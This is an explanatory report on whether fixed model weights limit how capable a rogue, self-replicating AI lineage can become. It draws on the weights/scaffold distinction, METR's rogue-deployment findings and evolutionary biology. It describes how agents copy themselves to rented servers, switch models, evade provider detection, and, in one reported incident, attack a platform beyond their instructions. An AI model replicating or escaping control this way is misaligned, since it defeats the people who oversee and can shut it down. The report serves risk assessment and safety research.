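# Do fixed model weights limit how capable a rogue AI lineage can become?

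## What a rogue AI lineage is and what its copies can inherit

A rogue AI lineage is a line of AI agents, each a copy of an earlier one, that runs and reproduces outside human control. An agent here means a program that uses a large language model to choose and carry out actions on a computer. For example, it writes code, runs it, reads the result and decides what to do next. AI safety researchers worry about lineages as well as single agents because, besides each agent getting better at its work, a lineage can improve over generations if the copies that survive and spread pass their altered instructions, notes and tools to their own copies.

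How capable such a lineage could become is an open question. In this report, capability means how hard a task the agent can complete at a stated reliability and budget. According to one argument, based partly on evolutionary biology, a lineage that can change only the instructions and tools around its model will improve quickly, then slowly, then hardly at all, because the model stays the same. A lineage that can retrain its model or replace it with a better one might escape that limit. Judging this argument requires a fairly exact idea of what an agent consists of and which parts a copy inherits.

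### Weights and scaffold

A coding agent that someone has set up on a rented server to fix bugs has a language model at its core. The model consists of weights, the numbers (often hundreds of billions of them) that it learns in training and that determine how it turns input into output. When the agent works, the model takes in text and computes a continuation, which engineers call inference. Inference doesn't change the weights, so the agent uses the same ones for its ten-thousandth bug as for its first.

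An agent with nothing but weights would start every task from scratch. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey by Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), describes the model as a stateless inference engine, meaning that it retains nothing from one call to the next. Continuity comes from the scaffold, which many engineers call a harness. The scaffold is everything around the weights that shapes what the agent does: prompts (its standing instructions), memory, tools, tests, and the control code that decides when to call the model and what to do with the answer. If the coding agent discovers on Monday that a particular test fails at random, it can use that fact on Tuesday only if a notes file records it and the control code includes the note in the model's input.

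Another way to make a lesson last is fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights by training it further, usually on far fewer examples than the original training used. The coding agent could collect a thousand of its successful repairs and train the model on them. If the training worked, the model would handle such bugs better, even without a note in its prompt.

Ren and colleagues put the distinction into symbols. They write an agent at time t as a pair, Aₜ = (θₜ, Σₜ), where θ stands for the weights and Σ for the scaffold, and they split the scaffold into prompts, memory, tools and control logic. In scaffold improvement the agent runs, its run yields some signal (a test result, a critique, a proposed edit), and an update rule turns that signal into a lasting change from Σₜ to Σₜ₊₁. The condition that matters here comes attached to the update:

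θₜ₊₁ = θₜ

This step leaves the weights θ unchanged, whereas weight improvement changes θ and leaves Σ unchanged (Σₜ₊₁ = Σₜ). A real agent can alternate between the two, but separating them lets us ask how much an agent can improve without changing its weights.

Ren and colleagues also define a temporary state, Xₜ, which an agent builds up while it works. It includes the conversation so far, half-formed plans and intermediate results. They leave it out of the agent's configuration because the system usually discards it when the task ends. So whatever the coding agent has figured out halfway through a repair is lost unless the agent saves it somewhere durable.

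An agent with fixed weights can still change its behavior, because what the model produces also depends on the text it receives, and a new tool gives it actions it did not have before. Ren and colleagues describe scaffold changes as typically faster, easier to undo and more dependent on context than changes to the weights, yet able to alter an agent's problem-solving substantially. Training takes longer, uses much more computation and affects everything the model does. This comparison does not establish whether scaffold changes eventually stop making the agent more capable.

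### What passes to a copy

If the coding agent copies itself to a second server, the copy may inherit its weights, scaffold text, tools, notes, money and access. Some of these are much easier to transfer than others.

A model's weights are far larger than the files that make one agent different from another. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a March 2026 essay on agents that spread by copying text, puts a model with 500 billion parameters at about one terabyte. The files that distinguish one agent from another in OpenClaw, a popular open-source framework for running agents, total roughly 50 kilobytes. Even if an agent has accumulated a megabyte of history and to-do lists, a slow home connection of 10 megabits per second can upload all its files in about a second. The weights would take more than nine days. A data centre has far faster links, but the weights would still take about a million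 times as long to transfer as the agent's files.

The parent doesn't have to send most of the scaffold, because the new copy can download the framework's code, which is in a public repository, and any standard tools the parent used. The parent has to pass on only its particular instructions, the tools it wrote for itself and its notes, because these exist nowhere else. These are also the parts that vary. In the essay's account, a mutation can be as simple as the model adding a line to its own files. The comparison with genes is loose, because a child can inherit a lesson its parent learned the day before, whereas a bacterium has no such general way to write its experience into its DNA.

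A copy can inherit the same lesson in different forms. Ren and colleagues treat a skill as a reusable update that an agent may store as a tool, an instruction, a memory entry, a piece of control logic or a change to the weights. For the coding agent, "check for the random test failure first" could be a sentence in the notes or a short script. Fine-tuning could also put it into the weights as a disposition, and then a copy would inherit it only if the copy included the terabyte of weights.

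Each descendant can have a full copy of the lineage's notes, but copying the key to a cryptocurrency wallet only gives more agents access to the same balance. Passwords can also be copied, but when the owner changes one, every descendant that relied on it loses access at once. A lineage with excellent notes could therefore still die out because it cannot pay for its servers.

ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents*, a news analysis of October 2026, draws on a paper by researchers at the National University of Singapore and Berkeley to list four conditions that an agent must meet together to pay its own way. It must earn revenue, hold the money in a wallet whose keys it possesses, buy its own computing power and replicate in order to persist. The article applies the list to the best-known incident of the year, in which about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI evaluation agents attacked the AI platform Hugging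 Face in July. Those agents earned nothing, held no funds and bought no computing power, since somebody else paid for all the machines they used. They can fairly be called rogue because they coordinated and went well outside their instructions, but they were not a lineage, because OpenAI had started them and they did not reproduce.

### Three kinds of lineage, and one that owns no weights

The difference between changing θ and changing Σ gives the terms that the rest of the argument needs.

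A fixed-weight lineage can change its scaffold but not its weights. Descendants of the coding agent may have better prompts, better tools and more notes, but they all run the same model as the first agent. A fine-tuning lineage can train its weights, so each generation may pass on a slightly different model. A weight-switching lineage can replace its weights with stronger ones that somebody else made, such as those of a newer open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The developer has already paid for the training, so the lineage only has to obtain the weights and find hardware that can run them.

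These terms describe what a lineage can do, and that can change. A fixed-weight lineage becomes a fine-tuning lineage as soon as it gets enough computing power for training.

Companies keep the weights of many of the strongest models on their own machines, and an agent uses such a model by sending text over the internet and receiving text back. If the coding agent works this way, it doesn't have the model's weights and so cannot copy them. It can still copy its instructions and notes to another server and let the new copy call the same service. That makes it a prompt-only replicator, meaning that its copies inherit text and tools and run on a model that someone else hosts.

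*Personality Self-Replicators* gives a harmless example. Alice asks her OpenClaw agent to make a copy of itself. While she sleeps, the agent uses her account to rent a virtual server, downloads the public framework, copies its personality files to the server and starts the new instance. By morning, two agents with the same personality are running, and the agent has not copied any model weights. The essay credits the idea to RepliBench, a set of replication tests that the UK's AI Security Institute published in 2025. RepliBench includes the case under the label "API only" (an API is the interface through which a program calls a hosted model).

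A prompt-only replicator does not fit neatly into any of the three kinds. It behaves as a fixed-weight lineage as long as it calls the same model. If it redirects its calls to a stronger model, it has switched weights without downloading anything or owning a graphics chip. The provider might even make the switch for it by upgrading the model behind the service. But the replicator depends on its provider, and a provider that recognises such agents can refuse to serve them. According to the essay, this is one of the main ways to shut them down, although agents can move to other providers and, as open models improve, to those as well. The essay also describes the threat as less severe than that of models that carry off their own weights, and closer to the problem of computer viruses.

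The author expects selection to make these agents better at surviving and multiplying, but only as far as the capability of "the underlying model or models" allows. This is the ceiling argument, and the author offers no experiment to support it. The plural "models" matters because the ceiling moves if the lineage can switch from one model to another.

The line also concerns survival and spread, which are not quite the same as capability. Biologists would call this fitness, which for a lineage means how many surviving copies a variant leaves in a given environment. The same author notes that the agents that spread best may be better planners, but may also just be more inclined to spread or better at acquiring resources. A variant that copies itself more often but can't do anything harder than before is fitter without being more capable.

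### What METR has found, and where the tests stand

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published an analysis of rogue replication in November 2024. Its researchers found no decisive barrier that would keep AI agents from acquiring computing power and multiplying outside human control. They disagreed about whether rogue agents would acquire the equivalent of more than 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia data-centre chips commonly used as a unit of AI computing power. METR then gave the threat model a lower priority. The disputed figure measures how large a rogue population might grow rather than how capable each member could become, but the two are connected if agents can use computing power to become more capable.

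METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. They were markedly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating adversaries than at engineering work whose results are easy to check. METR expected the robustness of potential rogue deployments to rise substantially within months and tentatively planned to repeat the assessment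 in late 2026.

This is probably the best-informed assessment by anyone outside the companies, since METR had access to their most capable internal models. However, companies could silently leave the pilot before approving the release of their information, and they could make redactions. A rogue deployment also need not copy itself, and one inside a company would run on that company's machines, so it would be using borrowed weights, as a prompt-only replicator does. The findings are relevant to whether a lineage could start, but much less to how it would develop over many generations. METR's president testified on the subject to the U.S. Senate on 30 September 2026, at a hearing on attacks by rogue AI agents (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

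AI agents have replicated themselves, but only under test conditions. *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*, in The Decoder, reports that frontier models' success rate in Palisade Research's trials rose from 6 to 81 percent within a year. The target machines were weakly defended, and the researchers had pointed them out to the agents. Anthropic's October 2026 study saw complete replication only in simplified tests, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes a prototype virus, built by academic researchers, that runs open-weight models on the computing power of the machines it infects. Nobody has reported a self-sustaining rogue population in the wild. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, classes full escape as hypothetical but says that break-ins and break-outs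 have already happened.

Nobody can say with much confidence how likely the step from test network to open internet is. In Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, finds "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in Anthropic's account, and Jessica Ji of Georgetown University puts the likelihood above zero but short of guaranteed. Whether a lineage can survive is a separate question from how capable it could become. A surviving population might well include some lineages tied to the weights they started with and others able to train or replace their weights. Which kind of lineage sets the limit on capability?

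## The long-term bacterial experiment and how far the comparison holds

The expectation that a fixed-weight lineage will level off draws on an idea from evolutionary biology. A population in an unchanging environment improves quickly at first, then more and more slowly as it nears a fitness peak, where every small available change lowers fitness. A simple mathematical model explains why this should happen, and since 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski and his colleagues have kept bacteria in conditions close to those the model assumes. However, the evidence from the model and the bacteria is not enough to support the argument about AI.

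### Why improvement slows near a peak

The statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published the model in 1930. It represents an organism as a point in a space with n dimensions, one for each trait, such as the thickness of its cell wall or the rate at which it takes up sugar. Another point, the optimum, is the best combination of traits for the environment, and fitness falls as the distance d between the two points grows. A mutation moves the organism a distance r in a random direction and helps if it brings the organism closer to the optimum.

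Suppose θ is the angle between the direction of the mutation and the direction of the optimum. The new squared distance is d² + r² − 2dr cos θ, which is smaller than d² only if cos θ is greater than r/2d. So a mutation has to point towards the optimum, and it has to point there more exactly the larger it is compared with the distance left. With many traits this is hard to do by luck, because a random direction is usually almost at right angles to the one that matters. For large n, cos θ roughly follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. The chance that a mutation helps is therefore about

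1 − Φ(r√n / 2d)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

For mutations of size r = 0.1 in an organism with n = 100 traits, the expression in brackets is 0.1 × 10 / 2 = 0.5 at a distance of d = 1, and the chance that a mutation helps is about 31%. At d = 0.25, when the organism has covered three quarters of the distance, the expression is 0.1 × 10 / 0.5 = 2, and the chance has fallen to about 2.3%.

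At d = 0.25, a smaller mutation of size 0.025 still helps about 31% of the time, but it can bring the organism at most a quarter as far as the larger one could. So improvement in Fisher's model continues in smaller and smaller steps instead of stopping short of the optimum. The model assumes a single, fixed optimum, so it can't be used to show whether real populations have one.

### Sixty thousand generations in the same medium

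Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single ancestor. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015) describe the daily routine in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*. Every 24 hours, a researcher moves 0.1 millilitres of each culture into 9.9 millilitres of fresh medium containing a small amount of glucose. The bacteria then multiply a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 generations. Every 500 generations, the team freezes samples. The bacteria revive when thawed, so the team can mix an evolved population with its ancestor, let the two compete for the same glucose and measure how much each grows. Fitness, w, is the evolved population's growth rate divided by the ancestor's, so the ancestor's fitness is 1. The experiment had reached 73,500 generations when the COVID-19 pandemic forced the team to freeze it, according to *The stagnation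 paradox*.

In the first 2,000 generations or so, single mutations had large effects and fitness rose in visible steps, as Lenski recalls in *What is adaptation by natural selection?* Then progress slowed. Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski published the fitness curve over 50,000 generations in *Science* in 2013 and compared two formulas for it, with t as the number of generations:

- a hyperbola, w = 1 + 0.7007t / (t + 4431)
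- a power law, w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.0950

The hyperbola can never rise above a fitness of 1.7007. The power law has no upper limit, but its growth slows sharply. Under the power law, fitness reaches about 1.37 after the first 5,000 generations, and the last 5,000 of the 50,000 add only about 1%. A population would need about 286,000 generations, or almost 120 years of daily transfers, to reach a fitness of 2.

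The gains shrank, but the experiment did not show that the bacteria were near a peak. A hyperbola, which has an upper limit, and a power law, which has none, both fitted the data well, but the power law fitted much better. The LTEE, the experiment's website, shows a stronger test, in which the researchers fitted both curves to only the first 20,000 generations and compared them with later data. The power law predicted the later fitness accurately, while the hyperbola's predictions were too low. Lenski and colleagues then ran more than 1,100 new competitions with nine of the populations. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, the hyperbola predicted a gain of 1.3% and the power law 3.9%. The bacteria gained 5.1%, and all nine populations were still improving. A limit could still exist at a higher fitness than anyone has measured, but the results support expecting improvement to keep slowing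 rather than to stop.

Diminishing-returns epistasis partly explains the slowing. Epistasis means that a mutation's effect depends on which other mutations the organism already has. With diminishing returns, a mutation that would give the ancestor a large advantage gives a smaller one to a fitter descendant. Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski built a model that combined this effect with clonal interference, in which bacteria carrying different helpful mutations compete and some of those mutations die out. The model produced a power law. Wiser (2015) later found the same type of curve in Avida, a computer system in which small programs copy themselves and mutate, so the pattern may not depend on anything peculiar to bacteria.

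However, the cause of a slowdown is hard to infer from the fitness curve alone. Good and Desai (2014), in *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics*, reanalysed the bacterial data and confirmed the slowdown, with nearly two thirds of the total fitness gain coming in the first 5,000 generations. But they showed that a population could also slow down without any epistasis, because it uses up a finite supply of helpful mutations. To separate the explanations, they had to count mutations as well as measure fitness. About half of the mutations had accumulated after generation 10,000, when fitness was already rising slowly, and most of the roughly 60 mutations in the later samples were probably helpful. The data fitted an initial burst of diminishing returns followed by a long period in which helpful mutations kept arriving at a steady rate. Likewise, if an AI agent's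 test scores flatten, an observer would need a record of its changes as well as its scores to tell whether it has run out of useful changes or still finds plenty that each help less.

Only one population evolved the ability to grow on citrate, which the researchers include in the medium for chemical reasons and which the ancestor could not use as food. The experimenters had changed nothing, but these bacteria now had a second food source, so previously useless mutations that improved their use of citrate became beneficial. Similarly, an AI lineage might learn to run training jobs on graphics chips that it had already been renting for something else, which would greatly expand its possibilities without any visible change in its environment.

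### Two reasons to level off

Suppose the coding agent now copies itself from server to server without permission. Each running agent corresponds to a bacterium, and each copying event to a cell division. The genome corresponds to everything durable that a copy receives: its instructions, tools, notes and weights. A mutation is an edit to any of these. Servers, money and access to a model replace glucose. Shutdowns and unpaid bills replace the daily dilution, but dilution removes 99% of the bacteria more or less at random, while defenders remove the agents they detect. The measure of fitness is the number of surviving copies instead of the growth rate.

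The comparison fails at the genome. Any part of a bacterium's DNA can mutate, including the parts that control mutation. Three of the nine populations that Lenski and colleagues tested had evolved much higher mutation rates, and populations of this kind gained fitness faster. A fixed-weight lineage has a frozen part, and by size it is nearly everything. An agent with a terabyte of weights and 50 kilobytes of files of its own can alter about one part in twenty million of what it runs on. (Bytes are a poor measure of influence, since one sentence of instructions can change an agent's behavior a great deal.)

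A lineage might level off for two reasons. Its environment may be constant, so that it has already made most of the changes that help there, or its variation may be restricted, so that the changes that would help lie in the part it cannot alter. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) includes an extreme case of restricted variation in a mathematical model of populations whose environment has changed. In the simplest version, individuals inherit a fixed behavior and mutations do not occur. If no individual carries the behavior that the new environment favors, selection has nothing to spread, and the population never adapts.

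| | Any inherited part can vary | Some inherited parts are frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Constant environment | Lenski's bacteria in the same medium every day | A fixed-weight coding agent that keeps rewriting its scaffold for the same set of bugs |
| Changing environment | Bacteria that face one new antibiotic after another | Lo and Zhao's population in which nobody carries the newly favored behavior |

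Lenski's experiment belongs in the top left of this table and a fixed-weight rogue lineage in the bottom right, so they share neither condition. The bacteria's adaptation slowed because their environment was constant, even though their whole genome could vary. A rogue lineage on the open internet would face providers that close accounts, defenders that patch their machines, changing prices and other agents competing for the same money. If its capability levels off, the cause will probably be restricted variation, and the bacterial experiment provides almost no evidence about that.

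The capability ceiling V*(W), the best performance that any scaffold the agent can build could draw from weights W, may well exist for reasons that have nothing to do with bacteria. But the fitness curve of *E. coli* is not evidence for it. Some evidence from biology also counts against a ceiling, since humans have accumulated enormous abilities through culture on a nearly fixed genome.

### Fitness is not capability

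We could predict a lineage's fitness perfectly and still not know how capable its members are. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, stress that a genotype's fitness is specific to one environment, including the other organisms in it. They also show that two common ways of measuring relative fitness, per growth cycle and per generation, can rank the same mutants differently. Lenski's bacteria illustrate how narrow the concept of fitness is. They beat their ancestor when the two share a flask, but *The stagnation paradox* quotes an earlier report that the evolved populations produce fewer cells than the ancestor when each grows alone.

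Selection on an AI lineage would favor variants that copy themselves cheaply and quickly and that avoid shutdown. Suppose one descendant of the coding agent spends half its budget on planning and checking its work, so it can fix bugs that its siblings can't. If easy repairs earn enough to pay for a server, this descendant will leave fewer copies because its costs are higher. After some generations, the lineage may consist almost entirely of quick agents that do little planning or checking. It would then be at a fitness peak, even though its members perform well below what their weights allow.

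Something like this happened in *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026), which used very small language models, with about 10,000 to 1.2 million parameters. A model reproduces by outputting a text, which Hintze calls the genome, and a controlled environment runs this text as a program. The program trains a new model on the same text, and if the training works, the new model can output the text in turn. Language models pick each symbol with some randomness, so the child's text sometimes differs from the parent's, and these differences are the mutations.

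Hintze selected one lineage for accurate copies that took few calculations. The number of calculations per copy fell more than 20,000-fold, from 60 trillion to 2.6 billion. The models also lost their attention layer, which a transformer (the usual design of language models) uses to relate one part of a text to another. A model that only has to repeat one fixed string can do without this layer, but almost any harder language task would need it. The descendants were therefore much fitter than their ancestor by the experiment's measure, even though they had lost a component important for other tasks.

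Abilities that bring no advantage can also decay without selection against them. Another lineage carried 100 facts in its genome, and its first model could answer a question about each. The experiment did not reward correct answers. After 300 steps, 26 of the 100 lines had mutated and the model answered 84 questions correctly. The model was small and the conditions were artificial, but a rogue lineage's notes could probably decay in the same way if its members rewrote them often and only a few of the notes helped them survive.

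A lineage can also keep adapting for a long time without becoming more capable. For example, a provider might detect the agents by a phrase in their instructions, so the copies that happen to word it differently survive. The provider then switches to another sign, and the same thing happens again. Each round changes which variants survive, but the hardest task that any member can complete stays the same. Constant adaptation to new defences is therefore not evidence that a lineage has exceeded its capability ceiling, just as a stable number of copies is not evidence that it has reached that ceiling.

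Fitness and capability are related, though. Where harder work pays better, agents that can do it can rent more servers, so selection favors capability as far as customers will pay for it. We can only guess how strong this link would be in a real rogue population.

### Edits with a purpose

Bacterial mutations are random, whereas an AI agent can read an error message, form a hypothesis about the cause and edit the responsible tool. One could reasonably object that a theory of random mutation explains little about such an agent. In Fisher's model, the chance of a helpful change falls towards zero near the optimum because the direction of change is random. An agent that could tell where the optimum lies would avoid that problem.

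Lo and Zhao's model shows how much difference this could make. In their model an environment has two possible states, and a behavior is the probability with which individuals choose the action suited to one of them. A population grows fastest if this probability equals the probability of the state itself. Lo and Zhao then change the environment, so that the best value moves from 0.40 to 0.60. At the start, one individual in 10,000 already has the new behavior. They measure how many generations pass before the population has removed 99% of the growth it loses through being badly adapted, under three mechanisms:

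- Under Darwinian evolution, inherited behavior is fixed, and the few well-adapted individuals have to outgrow everybody else. This takes about 145 generations.
- Under Lamarckian evolution, badly adapted individuals also learn, and their offspring inherit what they learned. With each generation closing a tenth of the remaining gap, the population needs about 22 generations.
- Under agent-directed evolution, each generation first produces trial variants, and an outside evaluator picks the best one for further learning. With a single variant per generation, which can close at most half of the gap, the population needs about 6.2 generations.

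Ten variants per generation would bring the last figure down to 3.9. More variants always help, but the total benefit is limited if no single variant can close the whole gap. The order of the three mechanisms also depends on how well individuals learn. In this example, Lamarckian evolution would have a lower long-run rate than Darwinian evolution if individuals closed less than about 8% of the gap per generation.

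These differences in speed are large, but the optimum is an input to the model and every variant is assumed to move towards it, so all three mechanisms end at the same behavior. The result is therefore evidence about how quickly a lineage might reach a limit, not about how high that limit is. If fixed weights do impose a limit, an agent that edits itself intelligently should reach it sooner than one that makes random changes.

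The model can't address a stronger version of the objection because it has only one optimum. A bacterium improves by small steps, and usually no step can reduce its fitness much. An agent can rewrite an entire tool at once, even if every half-finished version would have been worse than the old one. It may therefore soon leave a fitness peak that would trap a bacterium. Directed variation could thus raise the level that a fixed-weight lineage reaches, as well as its speed. The lineage still couldn't exceed V*(W), which already accounts for the best scaffold that the agent can build.

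Lo and Zhao also consider an evaluator with the wrong target. The agents converge on that target, and more search only gets them there faster. A rogue lineage would be vulnerable to this problem because it would have to judge its own edits. If the coding agent keeps every change that raises its score on its own tests, and the tests are poor, the score can rise for many generations while the agent gets no better at supporting itself. In the model, natural selection eventually corrects the mistake because well-adapted individuals outgrow the others, but this can be extremely slow when the wrong target is close to the right one.

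### Selection without a breeder

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, raise a more basic doubt about whether Darwinian selection describes AI at all. They are responding to Dan Hendrycks, who argued in 2023 that natural selection will make advanced AI systems selfish and power-seeking. They accept that AI development satisfies the minimal conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some leave more descendants than others, and descendants resemble their parents. But dog breeding satisfies these conditions too, and it has produced many meek, obedient dogs. The traits that evolve depend on who or what does the selecting, and so far people decide which AI systems get built, copied and withdrawn.

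Boudry and Friederich list other differences. Improvements in AI spread between unrelated systems, whereas most organisms inherit only from their parents. Designers replace whole parts instead of making small modifications. It's also unclear where variation would come from. Most computer viruses replicate without mutating, so Boudry and Friederich count them as a marginal case of evolution.

The main part of this objection depends on a breeder, which a rogue lineage by definition doesn't have. Boudry and Friederich agree that if AI systems began to copy themselves without human supervision, they would be like domestic animals that have gone feral, and blind selection could take over again, provided that the copies varied. The lineages in question here can easily vary, because an agent can edit its own notes and instructions. However, Boudry and Friederich add that feral AI systems might be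 intelligent enough to plan their own evolution by explicit criteria, in which case selection wouldn't be blind even without humans.

That is possible, but a plan doesn't end selection. The agents choose which variants to make, but which variants last still depends on the servers, the money and the defenders. If one group of agents works on difficult skills and another works on copying itself, the second will soon make up most of the population unless the first can stop it, which would require control over copies on machines all over the world. A vastly superior intelligence might have such control, but assuming that here would presuppose an answer to the question of how capable a lineage can become.

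Boudry and Friederich criticize the inference from selection to selfishness, but the argument about fixed weights does not need selection. A single agent that never copied itself but kept rewriting its own scaffold would still have fixed weights. Darwinian reasoning is useful mainly for the separate question of whether a population will use the capability that its weights make available.

### What evolved in Hintze's language models

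Hintze's experiments come closest to a test of how far self-copying language models improve. He started one population of 100 models from a deliberately poor ancestor. Only about 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies, and since most copying errors broke the program, few offspring could reproduce. Every model received the same computing budget, so a model that used less of it for training had more left for producing offspring. A model that copied itself more accurately had more offspring that worked. After 16 generations, 92% of offspring were exact copies. Two mutations, from generations 2 and 3, accounted for the improvement. One made the model slightly wider, and the other raised its learning rate.

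With accuracy at 92% and a maximum of 100%, copying had little room left to improve. This kind of levelling off is rather uninteresting because it comes from the limit of the measure. The same limit applies to a lineage that Hintze selected on a simple game. Its genome contained a controller, a table of 64 letters that steers a catcher towards small falling blocks and away from large ones. The ancestor got 47.5% of the trials right. The lineage reached 80% after 8 steps, 90% after 41 and 96% after 72, and it found a perfect controller at step 107. The first 8 steps gained more than the other 99 combined. The curve resembles the early part of the bacterial one, but it ended because the lineage reached the game's maximum score.

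A third experiment used the same game, but the models did not train their offspring. Each model's output was a program that copied the model's own weights and altered some of them at random, so the weights served as the genome. Hintze ran populations at four mutation rates for up to 5,000 generations. On average, the working models rose from 50% correct to only 57–60%, and no population came near a perfect controller. Many populations died out because most mutations that had any effect damaged the copying program. Twelve populations avoided this because a mutation in each turned the instruction that alters the weights into a comment, which the computer ignores. From then on, these models copied themselves perfectly and stopped evolving.

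The stall came from how the populations varied, not from the environment, since a perfect controller exists and the other lineage had found one. In that lineage, a piece of code directed most of the changes to the 64 letters of the controller and left the copying program nearly untouched. In the weight-mutating populations, any weight could change, which did more harm than good. The two experiments also differed in other ways, such as how they encoded the controller and chose parents, so this is not a clean comparison. Still, it suggests that a frozen part may not be simply a handicap. Because its weights cannot be damaged by a bad change, a fixed-weight lineage can experiment with its notes and tools without putting the model that does the experimenting at risk.

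Hintze also tried a real pre-trained model, Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest available. This parent model generated text, and a child model with random initial weights learned from it. After 2 billion tokens (units of text), which took about two days on a rented data-centre chip, the child had about a third of its parent's margin over chance on standard tests. Hintze's best-fitting curve levelled off at 41% of that margin, although a straight line fitted the results equally well. He measured only one generation, but he expects each further generation to lose more. A lineage that reproduced by teaching this way would probably become less capable over time, even if every child copied the genome without error.

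Hintze concludes that large, capable models are not on a path to Darwinian evolution at present, because teaching loses too much and a model that copies its weight file exactly passes on no variation. The second reason is correct for the weights, but agents with identical weights can still differ in their scaffolds. None of Hintze's evolving populations was a fixed-weight lineage, in which the weights stay the same and only the surrounding text and tools change.

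## The argument that fixed weights set a ceiling

In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) argue, with explicit assumptions and proofs, that a frozen model imposes an eventual ceiling on coding agents that revise their own work. An agent's progress may slow down and speed up again before it reaches that ceiling. The same reasoning applies to rogue populations. Part of the conclusion follows from simple arithmetic, and the rest depends on two assumptions that nobody has measured.

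### The system and its two assumptions

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues represent a self-improving system as S = (W, C), where W is the frozen weights and C is the rewritable scaffold, much as Ren and colleagues do with θ and Σ. They compare W to a craftsman's hands and C to his workshop. A sharper tool lets the same hands do more, but rearranging the workshop does not make them more dexterous.

In each round, the agent has a draft, such as a half-repaired program, and chooses an edit from its reachable set, meaning all the changes it can make and check with its present scaffold. A function V scores the quality of every draft from 0 to 1. To apply this to a rogue lineage, we can treat each generation as a round and the inherited scaffold as the draft, so that V measures how well an agent with that scaffold performs.

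The first assumption, M1, is that rewriting the scaffold can enlarge the reachable set while the weights stay the same. Suppose the coding agent is working on a program whose test fails at random. When the test fails after a repair, the agent can't tell whether the repair was wrong, so it discards some good repairs. Then it writes a small script that runs the test in isolation. The agent can now check repairs that it couldn't check before, and it can use the script in every later round. An agent that can do this is quite ordinary. For example, Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's public framework for testing models, includes an agent with a command line and a Python interpreter, which is all it needs to write such a script.

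The second assumption, M2, is that the weights have a best attainable quality, V*(W), which no scaffold the model can construct will exceed.

M1 is harder to apply than the example suggests. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues admit that there is no sharp distinction between reasoning and making tools. For example, writing a new test is ordinary reasoning about a program, but running it has the effect of a new tool because it lets the agent check more edits. They have no principled way to decide which actions enlarge the reachable set, so an observer can't count the enlargements just by watching an agent.

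### Why the gains must shrink

Suppose that round t raises the expected quality by at least some positive amount ηₜ. After T rounds, the expected quality is at least the starting quality V₀ plus all the gains so far. Quality cannot exceed 1, so the gains can never add up to more than 1 − V₀. This is Theorem 2 of the paper. The first half of Proposition 3 replaces the 1 with any fixed bound B:

η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ B − V₀

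The gains must shrink to zero because quality starts at V₀ and cannot pass the bound B. For any positive gain c, however small, at most (B − V₀)/c rounds can gain c or more, since more than that would carry quality past B. If quality starts at 0.5 and the bound is 0.9, at most four rounds can gain 0.1 or more, and at most 40 can gain 0.01 or more.

However, those 40 rounds could come at any time. An agent might gain almost nothing for a year and then improve a lot in a week. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues describe the result as "strict diminishing returns", but the proof shows only that large gains must run out eventually, not that each round gains less than the one before.

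In a smoother case, each round closes a fifth of the remaining gap. With the same start and bound, quality after t rounds is

Vₜ = 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.8ᵗ

The first round raises quality by 0.08, while the tenth raises it by only about 0.011, to about 0.86. Another ten rounds would bring it to about 0.895.

Corollary 4 applies this to frozen weights. Under M2, V*(W) can serve as the bound B, so the system levels off at or below V*(W). It could go higher only by changing its weights or architecture, because M2 covers every scaffold it can build. The authors checked the algebra with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, partly because they had drafted the paper with substantial help from AI. They note that Lean can't check whether M1 and M2 are true of real agents.

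The proof also assumes that quality rises on average in every round. A rogue lineage might not satisfy this, since selection for copying that uses few resources can make its members less capable. M2 would still keep quality below V*(W), but it could rise and fall indefinitely instead of approaching a limit.

### Speeding up below the same ceiling

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues use the word "ceiling" in two senses. In Corollary 4, only new weights can raise the ceiling, but in their advice to programmers, new tools can raise it too. The two statements are compatible if the first refers to V*(W), the best quality an agent with weights W can reach with any scaffold it could build, and the second refers to V*(W, C), the best it can reach with its present scaffold C. A new tool can raise V*(W, C), but never above V*(W).

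Suppose the coding agent's weights would allow a quality of 0.9, but random test failures limit it to 0.7 with its current tools. Quality again starts at 0.5, and each round closes a fifth of the gap to the current limit. After round 10, the agent writes the isolation script, which raises the limit to 0.9.

| Round | Quality if the limit is 0.9 throughout | Quality if the limit rises from 0.7 to 0.9 after round 10 |
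|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| 11 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| 15 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

In the right-hand column, the gain is about 0.005 in round 10 and about 0.044 in round 11, or eight times as much. Someone who fitted a curve to the first ten rounds would have put the limit at 0.7 and expected almost no further progress. The weights were the same throughout, and the total gain still can't exceed 0.4.

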